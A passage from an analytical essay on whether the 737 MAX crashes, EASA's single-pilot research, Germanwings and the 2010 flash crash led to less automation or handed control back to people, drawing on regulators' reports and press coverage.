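MCAS stayed on the MAX. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft with the system on and off and found its basic stall behaviour acceptable both ways, but without MCAS it would still have broken the rules on how the control column feels. To remove the software, Boeing would have had to find another way to make the column heavier, or regulators would have had to relax the rules. Either would have returned much more control to pilots than they got.

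### The safety board's advice

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in September 2019 that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...", according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time accounting for all the alarms that might go off together. It also wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

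In its remaining recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for such assessments and write them into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that nobody could estimate how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design, but the NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019. The board also wanted airliners to have diagnostic tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first. Research on emergencies had found that competing alarms can narrow people's attention and delay their response, and the board saw a parallel with the confusing messages on Air France 447.

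The board allowed for better training and procedures, but it did not ask anyone to reduce automation. Its central point was that designers had overestimated pilots. Designers who agree can make failures less severe, make the displays clearer or automate the response, so the board's advice, like Bainbridge's argument, can support opposite remedies.

### The 2020 law and the newer MAX models

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the MAX returned to service. For years Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate the approval of new designs to manufacturers' employees. The new law required the agency to change its procedures substantially, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes, and added requirements for safety assessments and studies of how crews use the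 equipment. The law changed how the FAA approves aircraft but left designers to decide how to divide work between pilots and software.

One provision dealt more directly with the cockpit by setting a modern standard for the systems that alert crews to failures. Two unfinished versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were going to miss its deadline. Congress waived the deadline for both in December 2022, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. In exchange, it required Boeing and the airlines to fit certain improvements to the entire MAX fleet after the MAX 10 was approved.

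The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists two improvements: a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which checks the sensors, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Aircraft for which manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020 have to meet the general alerting standard. The MAX therefore got these two improvements instead of the full standard that Congress had first set.

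The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes that included updated flight-control software and better cockpit alerts (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 law, though the waiver on alerting qualifies that description. The MAX 10's approval set deadlines for the whole fleet. Newly built MAX aircraft must have both improvements from October 2027, and airlines cannot fly older ones without them after October 2029, eleven years after Lion Air 610.

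### What the enhanced sensor system does

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that look for departures from patterns engineers noticed in working sensor vanes. For example, a vane should briefly swing to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If a bird hits the vane, it may swing to a very high value and lose the current that heats it. When a monitor finds a fault, it blocks the bad reading or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see a message identifying the failed sensor.

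At present, a crew with a suspect sensor has to work through a long checklist. The monitors take over part of that diagnosis, which the pilots of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 had to attempt while the control column was shaking. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and its predecessor and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in them. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence about new ones. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a working sensor.

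The other improvement is a physical switch that stops the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had concluded that the constant noise and vibration made it harder to keep flying safely, and it required the switch as a condition of supporting the MAX's return. Pilots can now silence a stall warning they judge to be false. Together with the single activation and the limit on MCAS, the switch gives pilots more authority. That gain has lasted since 2020, the newer models extend it, and the law will soon require the switch throughout the fleet. This is a reversal, but only for one trim function and one set of warnings.

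### Boeing's case for more automation

In December 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, The Wall Street Journal's *MAX Crashes Strengthen Resolve of Boeing to Automate Flight* reported that the crashes had made the company more committed to moving control from pilots to computers. Current and former officials told the newspaper that average pilots might not react to problems, including those with automation, as quickly or as well as designers had traditionally assumed. Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chairman and soon to be its chief executive, had told CNBC in November that the company would ultimately have to "almost—almost—make these planes fly on their own".

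This is a clear example of advance. Boeing's officials argued for giving computers more of the flying, based on the same observation about pilots that the NTSB had used to ask for more realistic testing and clearer alarms. The argument has some force. MCAS failed because it was crude automation that relied on one sensor, and a better system would have compared two. Aviation's safety record also supports the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) puts fatal airliner accidents worldwide at about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 and under 0.4 in 2017, a period in which computers took over much of the flying. Training, engines and regulation also changed over those forty years, so automation cannot explain all of the decline.

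It is less clear that the crashes caused Boeing's commitment. According to the Journal, executives at Boeing and other manufacturers had wanted more sophisticated automation for some time. Boeing had already flown a prototype of a fully autonomous passenger vehicle before the second crash, and was also working on a pilotless cargo aircraft. Boeing had traditionally let crews overrule the computers, while Airbus had set limits that pilots could not normally exceed, but that difference had been shrinking for years. Boeing's public statements also call for caution, because the company had an interest in talking about how slowly pilots react after its own software had just overpowered two crews.

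Boeing's formal plans were more mixed than Calhoun's remark suggested. In September 2019 its board adopted the findings of a five-month internal review. *Boeing to re-evaluate flight deck design and operations after MAX crashes* (Creedy, 2019) reported that the company would work with airlines to re-examine its assumptions about cockpits, with "future pilot populations" in mind, and would also recommend pilot training beyond the traditional programme. The Journal's sources said that Boeing wanted more automation without abandoning its pilot-centred approach.

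Seven years later, the MAX 10 is still far from flying itself. It has two pilots, and Boeing's main additions to it in response to the crashes are a switch for the crew and software that checks a sensor. These are repairs, and so far Boeing has moved toward more automation mainly in its public statements. That does not prove that Calhoun's plan has lapsed, since he said "ultimately" and the MAX 10 is a version of an old design. A completely new Boeing cockpit would be a better test.

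Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, said in the Journal's article that engineers become "very enamored with their automation" and, when they assume it is perfect, do not design the defences that pilots need. MCAS fits her description only in part, because Boeing had considered that the system might act by mistake and relied on a near-perfect pilot to deal with it. But the crews still lacked the defences she described. They had no alert that identified the faulty sensor and had to work out the problem among alarms that pointed to other problems.

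Her objection also applies to the new monitors, which could miss a fault that nobody anticipated. Boeing says that if a bad reading gets past the software, the crew can use the new switch to stop the shaking and work through the checklist themselves. The company added the switch after a regulator demanded it.

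## Did the accidents stop plans for a single pilot at the controls?

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers want to relax this requirement. Their proposals, known together as reduced-crew operations, would leave one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight.

The more modest proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, is for long flights. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but in cruise one would fly while the other slept outside the cockpit. Airlines now put a third or fourth pilot on many long flights so that the crew can take turns to rest. Under this proposal, two might be enough. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

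Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls while their colleague uses the toilet or naps for up to 45 minutes. The cruise proposal would extend these periods to about two and a half hours.

### Testing one pilot against two

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, with the German Aerospace Centre as a partner. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. They compared how a crew would handle situations such as an engine failure, a fire or a sick passenger if both pilots were on duty and if one was asleep. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep. The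 other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and emergencies.

A lone pilot might fall ill with nobody to notice. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could do as well. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat them. Software can check for illogical inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot about every 15 minutes, but a check might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

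Tiredness is a more ordinary danger. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot cannot help immediately either. Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment did not find that it made crews perform worse, even when they had to deal with an engine fire. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire broke out. Crews also said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. A rule could keep a newly woken pilot away from the controls for a fixed time, but most participants in the other experiment had difficulty following such a rule. Some emergencies leave no time to recover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure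 at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeper would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot picked the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned. One error isn't enough to tell how often this would happen, but almost all the participants worried about the lack of cross-checking. Computers might check predictable tasks, though not every decision. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the whole period, although healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

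Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that one pilot is more dangerous. Manufacturers had given the researchers few details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so in many situations they could not judge whether those systems would work. But EASA required equal safety, and those who wanted to remove a pilot had to prove it.

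The prospects for whole flights with one pilot were worse. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The contrast is large, although the data are old and charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways too.

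An airliner with one pilot would need to choose an airport and land by itself if that pilot collapsed. An aircraft that can do this hardly needs a pilot for routine flying. The pilot would mostly monitor the automation and then, without warning, have to make a difficult decision. Bainbridge criticised the same division of work in 1983.

### EASA's smart cockpit

EASA said both ideas would need new cockpit technology and more research before it explored them further. It described a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload, monitor their alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Airlines would first have to use this equipment with two pilots on board, and the data from those flights would have to show that it made flying safer.

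This protects the second pilot for now, but it gives manufacturers a way to remove that pilot later. If the monitoring works well for years with two pilots, manufacturers will have much of the evidence they lacked in 2025.

EASA had shown caution before the study's results came out. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, notes that the agency's safety plan of January 2025, five months earlier, already said the cockpit would have to change. EASA had opened a rulemaking task to introduce the cruise proposal. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* (2026) gives that task a new title, about the safe use of smart cockpits, and lists it as on hold.

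Airbus had presented the cruise proposal in December 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. Rutten and colleagues list its design aims, which included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing the risk of error and allowing safe toilet breaks. Airbus also said it wanted to preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities. After the study, Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Dragonfly, Airbus's project on advanced automation, might stay in research for the coming years. In *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, AVweb was less sure how much the decision would delay manufacturers, since they were already working on the missing technology.

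The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the finding. Juan-Carlos Lozano, a director of its technical board, called the push for one pilot in cruise "commercially driven", according to Flyer's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. However, Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flying hours, and they found no sign of such a change.

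The unions did not treat the matter as settled, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign for two pilots on every passenger flight. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the American pilots' union ALPA, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can take over from each other. The EASA study had looked for ways to replace the same three functions.

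By then no airline had permission to fly passengers in Europe under either proposal, but work on cockpit automation continued. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI systems in different areas of aviation. The agency also expected to finish fully revising its safety plan towards the end of 2026, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025). The revised plan, which applies from 2027, could change the status of the suspended task.

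### Whether earlier crashes mattered

The Air France 447 emergency happened at night, in cruise, with the captain resting, so it would have been a natural test case for the cruise proposal. Yet Rutten and colleagues name neither it nor any other airline accident in their final report. The bibliography of the companion report on single-pilot flights lists the crash of a small Cessna jet and the in-flight death of a Turkish Airlines pilot in 2024, but not Air France 447 or the 737 MAX crashes.

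The crashes may still have had an indirect influence. The researchers worried that a sudden autopilot fault could startle a lone pilot, much as the BEA had worried about startled crews, and past accidents probably prompted some of the research they used. But their main objections concerned sleep, illness and the lack of a second opinion. They could have raised these objections even if neither Air France 447 nor the MAX had crashed.

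The timing also suggests that the crashes did not deter manufacturers. Airbus presented its plans thirteen years after Air France 447 and two years after regulators let the MAX fly again. Air France 447 may have made the cruise proposal slightly easier to achieve. According to Rutten and colleagues, leaving one pilot alone requires an autopilot that keeps working after a system failure. Airbus's later upgrades partly meet this requirement by keeping the autopilot on when airspeed data fail.

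The influence of the unions is harder to judge. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, calls the subject "very sensitive" and says that it drew growing attention from unions and professional associations. In September 2023, EASA asked the project to stop updating and promoting its own website. The project also stayed off LinkedIn and away from public conferences. Its consultation group included pilots' associations, but also Airbus, Embraer and Dassault. Opposition probably made EASA more careful about publicity, and it may have made the agency less eager to write new rules. There is no evidence that it changed the findings, and detecting a sick pilot would be a problem even without union opposition.

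Plans to remove a pilot have paused, but there is little sign that an accident caused the pause. The best-supported explanation is that the technology to replace the second pilot was not ready and EASA required proof of equal safety before it would change the rule.

The United States recently ended one form of single-pilot flying in business jets. Since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ends the practice. It mentions a crash in May 2025 that killed six people, and another accident that December. But the FAA had already begun its review in 2024, after learning that some companies were offering training under other companies' exemptions. It found falsified records and improper tests, and it also found that these aircraft, when flown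 by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations approved for one. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per hour flown, so heavier use could explain part of the difference.

The second pilot is coming back to these jets, but it is too early to call this a lasting reversal. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of either crash, and the FAA complained about poor training and oversight, not automation.

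### Two people in the cockpit after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Automation did not cause the crash, but EASA responded within days by recommending that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. The second person did not have to be a pilot, so a flight attendant could step in while one pilot went to the toilet.

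A task force that EASA set up after the crash supported keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. This was the first of its six recommendations of 16 July 2015, which Hunter lists in *No evidence for EASA pilot screening plans*. In 2016, less than two years after the original recommendation, EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines decide, after assessing the risks, whether to leave a pilot alone.

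Fading attention may be one reason the firm recommendation that nobody should be alone in the cockpit did not last, but there are other possible reasons. The measure took cabin crew away from their work on many flights to guard against a very rare act, and EASA may have decided that the benefit was too small. SKYbrary's *Pilot Health* (2022) describes significant scrutiny of pilots' mental health by airlines and regulators in the years after the crash, and this scrutiny lasted longer than the firm recommendation.

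The legal status of the two measures probably mattered too. EASA could relax the advice it issued after the Germanwings crash without changing any law, but the requirement for two pilots is part of a European regulation. Pilots' unions campaign to keep it, and a manufacturer that wants it changed has to show that the alternative is equally safe.

In 2024 a Lufthansa copilot became incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. The aircraft continued for about ten minutes with only the autopilot flying, according to the Spanish investigation described in Dubois's *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*. A flight attendant in the other seat could not have flown the aircraft, but could have called for help at once.

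## Did the 2010 flash crash bring human market makers back?

A market maker is a trader or firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell the same share, at slightly different prices. This lets others trade immediately, without waiting for someone who wants the opposite deal. If the market maker buys at $25.00 and sells at $25.02, it keeps the two cents in return for the risk that the price falls before it can sell. That risk grows quickly in a panic, so market makers are most tempted to stop trading when others most need them.

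For most of the twentieth century, people made markets on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Each stock had a specialist, who stood at a fixed post, ran the auction and had a duty to trade with the firm's own money when buyers and sellers did not match. In 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with designated market makers, who have a lighter duty and do most of their ordinary trading through software. By then the business was leaving the floor. The exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79 per cent in January 2005 to 25 per cent in October 2009, according to figures the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published in January 2010.

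High-frequency trading firms had taken over much of the market making before the crash. Their computers send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and many of the firms act as market makers with no obligation to keep trading. The research firm TABB Group estimated that they accounted for about 61 per cent of American stock trading in 2009. Trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, had also mostly moved to computers. Hild (2011), an official at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported that 83 per cent of American futures and options volume was electronic in 2010.

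In 2010, many human market makers had only recently been replaced, so anyone who wanted to bring them back could still have found plenty who had done the job recently. The process plants Bainbridge described were already losing operators with recent practice.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

On 6 May 2010 investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, had fallen about 2.5 per cent. SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed what followed in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of that report.

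The crash began in the E-Mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Rather than hire a broker or enter the orders by hand, it used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale on this scale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

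Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. The program's sales target was 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the target for the next would be 900. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived.

High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts sold early in the flash crash and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it, and the price fell about 3 per cent. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy had dropped to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

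The fall was most abrupt at the end. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened to 26 ticks from the normal one (a tick is the smallest price step). At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

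The five-second halt was automatic and hardly long enough for a person to reconsider a trade. Prices might have recovered without it, but they began rising soon after, and the regulators' staff concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, and it sold more than half of its contracts after the halt, as prices rose.

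Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Market-making systems had stopped, as designed, so that people could check what was going on. It was the kind of sudden handover Bainbridge had warned about. People had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could cover only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

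With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at stub quotes, absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote something. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but over 20,000 trades, across more than 300 securities, were at least 60 per cent away from it. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of those 20,000-plus trades. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, and the Dow, which had fallen nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348.

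### What caused the crash

In a June 2010 survey cited in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of advisers to ordinary investors blamed the crash on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of every E-Mini transaction on 6 May 2010 and the three days before it. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In the final version, they emphasise that these firms did not change how they traded when prices fell. The firms normally kept their combined holdings below three or four thousand contracts, and continued to do so while someone was trying to sell 75,000. Keeping holdings this small is harmless on most days. A human market maker with the same limit and no duty to stay in the market might well have sold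 too, though more slowly.

The regulators' staff put more weight on the large sale. They did not name the seller, but MarketWatch notes that many people suspected Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The figures partly support the staff's view. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program sold about 35,000. Without the program, the imbalance would have disappeared, at least on paper. But more than half of what those investors sold came from outside the program.

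FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a trader who denied disrupting the market, arguing that the E-Mini rallied during the trade and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for less than a second. This defence would not clear the large seller, which sold nearly half its contracts before the halt.

In 2015, five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The authorities said that his large, constantly moving sell orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. He had turned off the program that placed them shortly before the steepest fall, so at most he helped to weaken a market that then collapsed under selling by others.

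These explanations are consistent with more than one remedy. One could respond to a shortage of buyers by putting people in charge when prices move too fast, as the New York Stock Exchange was already doing, or by having software block the worst trades.

### How the exchange handed volatile stocks to people

In March 2006 the exchange introduced liquidity replenishment points, which were price thresholds for each stock. If a stock's price moved past one in a short time, the exchange suspended automatic trading in that stock and switched to an auction, so that new buyers or sellers had time to come forward.

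The designated market maker could then "gap the quote", a manual procedure dating from 1994. If a flood of sell orders arrived and there were too few buyers, the market maker would publish a much wider gap than usual between the buying and selling prices, to signal the imbalance and attract buyers. No computer could trade automatically against that quote.

On 6 May the number of stocks crossing these thresholds began to climb well above average around 1:00 p.m., long before the large sale. The exchange later argued that the slowdowns had worked, because it had no erroneous trades that day. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, SEC and CFTC staff listed among their working hypotheses in May 2010 that the slowdowns had made matters worse, because only this exchange used them. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said differing rules across the exchanges had aggravated the disruption.

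When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock, trading continued elsewhere. A seller who waited in New York might get a sensible price, while an order sent to another exchange could be filled at a stub quote, a placeholder price far from the stock's recent value. Market makers on the floor could protect the customers who stayed with them, but they could not slow the whole market when about three-quarters of the trading in their stocks happened elsewhere. The joint report's list of lessons does not blame the exchange's slowdowns in particular, but it warns that a crisis can develop if many participants pause at the same time, each by its own rules.

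### Price limits and the end of the auctions

The SEC chose a rule, called limit up-limit down, that would apply to all exchanges at once. A computer sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. For large companies the band is usually 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops on every exchange for five minutes.

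The SEC approved the plan as a trial on 31 May 2012. It said that keeping the exchanges' own slowdowns as well could cause needless complexity, and that it expected the exchanges to drop them. The New York Stock Exchange dropped its slowdown in April 2013, but used most of its filing in the Federal Register (2013) to object "respectfully, but strenuously" to the change.

The exchange said that nobody had studied the effects of removing its slowdowns, and that the trial period was an ideal chance to run both systems together and collect data. The slowdowns generally had narrower thresholds than the new bands, so they would have acted earlier. They had also given the exchange time to talk to listed companies during market stress. The exchange accused the SEC of forcing markets "into a single mold", which Congress had said in 1975 it did not want. The exchange had an interest in keeping the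 slowdowns, since it had long used them to attract investors and companies. Still, the SEC had identified only a possible problem, and running both systems would have shown whether it was real. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* mentions some commentators' counterargument that the SEC preferred one mechanism across all exchanges. That preference is understandable, because differing rules had added to the confusion during the crash.

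For some weeks, the switch also left the largest stocks without protection from either system in the opening minutes and the last half hour of trading. The price limits at first covered those stocks only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., but the exchange had turned off its own slowdowns in them for the whole day. A second filing, in the Federal Register (2013) that June, brought the slowdowns back for the uncovered periods until the price limits applied then too. This return to the auction procedure was brief, because the limits covered every ordinary listed stock all day by 24 February 2014.

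The exchange had said it might ask to restore the slowdowns after the trial, but in January 2015 it abolished them. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015) describes the change, which removed the last slowdowns, by then confined to rights and warrants (securities that let the holder buy shares), and ended the manual gapping of quotes. An automatic trading collar replaced them. If the best buying price is $24.95 and the best selling price is $25.01, an incoming buy order can trade at up to $26.26 and a sell order at down to $22.45. The exchange cancels the rest of any order that reaches its collar.

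The price limits repaired an automated market by adding an automatic check, but they also removed a procedure that had given people control when machines were most likely to fail. People on the trading floor kept part of that role. After a five-minute halt, the exchange that lists a stock reopens it with an auction, and in New York the designated market maker runs the auction.

### The other reforms

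Most of the remaining changes also added automatic controls.

| Reform | What it does | Person or automatic control? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers, 2010 | Stopped trading in a stock for five minutes after a 10 per cent move within five minutes | Automatic |
| Rules for cancelling trades, 2010 | Set more objective thresholds for which trades to cancel | Neither; officials have less discretion |
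| Ban on stub quotes, 2010 | Makes market makers quote within a set distance of the best price | Automatic in practice, since software produces most quotes |
| Market Access Rule, 2010 | Makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange | Automatic |
| Large-trader reports and a shared audit trail, 2011–12 | Help regulators find out who traded what | People, but only as investigators afterwards |
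| New market-wide circuit breakers, 2013 | Halt all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Automatic |

Single-stock circuit breakers came first, and the SEC approved them in June 2010, five weeks after the crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that they applied across all American markets. They initially covered the S&P 500 companies, and limit up-limit down later replaced them. Market-wide breakers already existed, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them, so regulators lowered the thresholds.

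A five-minute automatic halt, sixty times as long as the pause in the E-Mini, gives a trader time to check the data, call a colleague or look for news. In May 2010 many firms had to make these checks while prices kept moving. The halt restores a small role for human judgement at trading firms, but it does not require anyone there to make a market when trading resumes.

### The CFTC's withdrawn rule

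The CFTC came closer to requiring human involvement. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have made firms that trade futures by algorithm test their programs, limit their orders and, in some cases, register with the agency. It would also have required qualified staff to monitor the programs continuously during trading. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly, and the proposal would not have required the staff to trade in place of the programs.

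The industry objected most strongly to a different provision, which would have let the CFTC inspect firms' source code without a subpoena. The agency softened the proposal in 2016, then withdrew the proposed rule in June 2020 by three votes to two. That December it instead adopted three general principles that require futures exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading but largely let them choose how.

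Automation had meanwhile continued. Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Finds Increasing Use of Automated Orders for Futures Contracts* describes a staff study of six years of trades in thirty of the most active contracts. The study found that traders increasingly used automated orders, with little effect on volatility over the long term. It did not focus on price swings within a single day, so it is weak evidence about the risk of another flash crash.

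### The trading floor since 2010

High-frequency firms' share of American stock trading fell after the crash, but that does not mean people took the work back. TABB Group estimated the share at about half in 2012, down from 61 per cent three years earlier, and estimates since then have mostly stayed near that level. Markets had become calmer, which leaves less profit for the fastest traders, and much of the remaining trading came from investors' own programs. Estimates also depend on which firms one counts as high-frequency.

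The number of people working on the New York floor is a more direct measure, though the available figures are rough. It fell from about 5,000 around 2000 to about 500 in early 2020, according to press reports. Much of that decline came before the flash crash, and the crash did not bring the jobs back.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, share prices fell so fast that the new market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times. The exchange closed its floor on 23 March. Trading continued electronically, and the designated market makers worked from elsewhere. Some brokers returned to the floor on 26 May, and some market makers returned in June.

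Market makers never resumed taking spoken orders from floor brokers for the closing auction, which sets a stock's official closing price each day. Spoken orders were impossible while the floor was empty, and the exchange continued to exclude them from the auction when brokers returned. In 2021 the SEC approved making the exclusion permanent. Brokers can still send orders for the close electronically.

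In January 2026 the exchange proposed to take market makers out of another floor procedure, the cross. In a cross, a broker matches one customer who wants to buy a stock with another who wants to sell it at the same price. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), the broker had 20 seconds to complete the last steps, which included announcing the trade aloud at the market maker's post so that anyone nearby could take part. The market maker then confirmed the announcement in the exchange's system.

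Under the new rule, the broker announces the cross electronically from a designated spot to every broker on the floor, and an exchange official records and acknowledges it. The exchange pointed out that customers now negotiate these trades elsewhere, and that a spoken announcement reaches only people near the post. It also said market makers would no longer learn of a trade before it was complete, although it thought they gained little from the advance notice. The SEC approved the proposal on 2 March 2026, having received no comment letters from market-making firms or anyone else (Federal Register, 2026).

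The cross still involves two people, a broker and an official, but the market maker has lost a role in it. The exchange did not cite the flash crash as a reason for the change. Sixteen years after the crash, it was adapting its rules to a floor where brokers no longer stand at a post all day.

### The case for the remaining market makers

The exchange's complaint in 2013 contains a good argument for keeping some people. Software can detect that a price has halved, but finding out why was harder on 6 May. A person can call the company and ask whether it has news. The designated market makers also have the most influence when a stock opens, closes or resumes trading after a halt, and taking a few minutes to think does little harm at those times.

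There is some evidence that floor traders make a difference. *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch, studies the closure of the trading floor in March 2020 by comparing stocks that lost their floor traders with similar stocks that had none. In the stocks that lost them, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew. The closure came at the height of a financial panic, so other factors could have affected the results, but the paper also examines the two partial reopenings and concludes that people who meet in person pass on information that algorithms lack. If this is right, the floor improves ordinary trading, which is different from stopping a crash.

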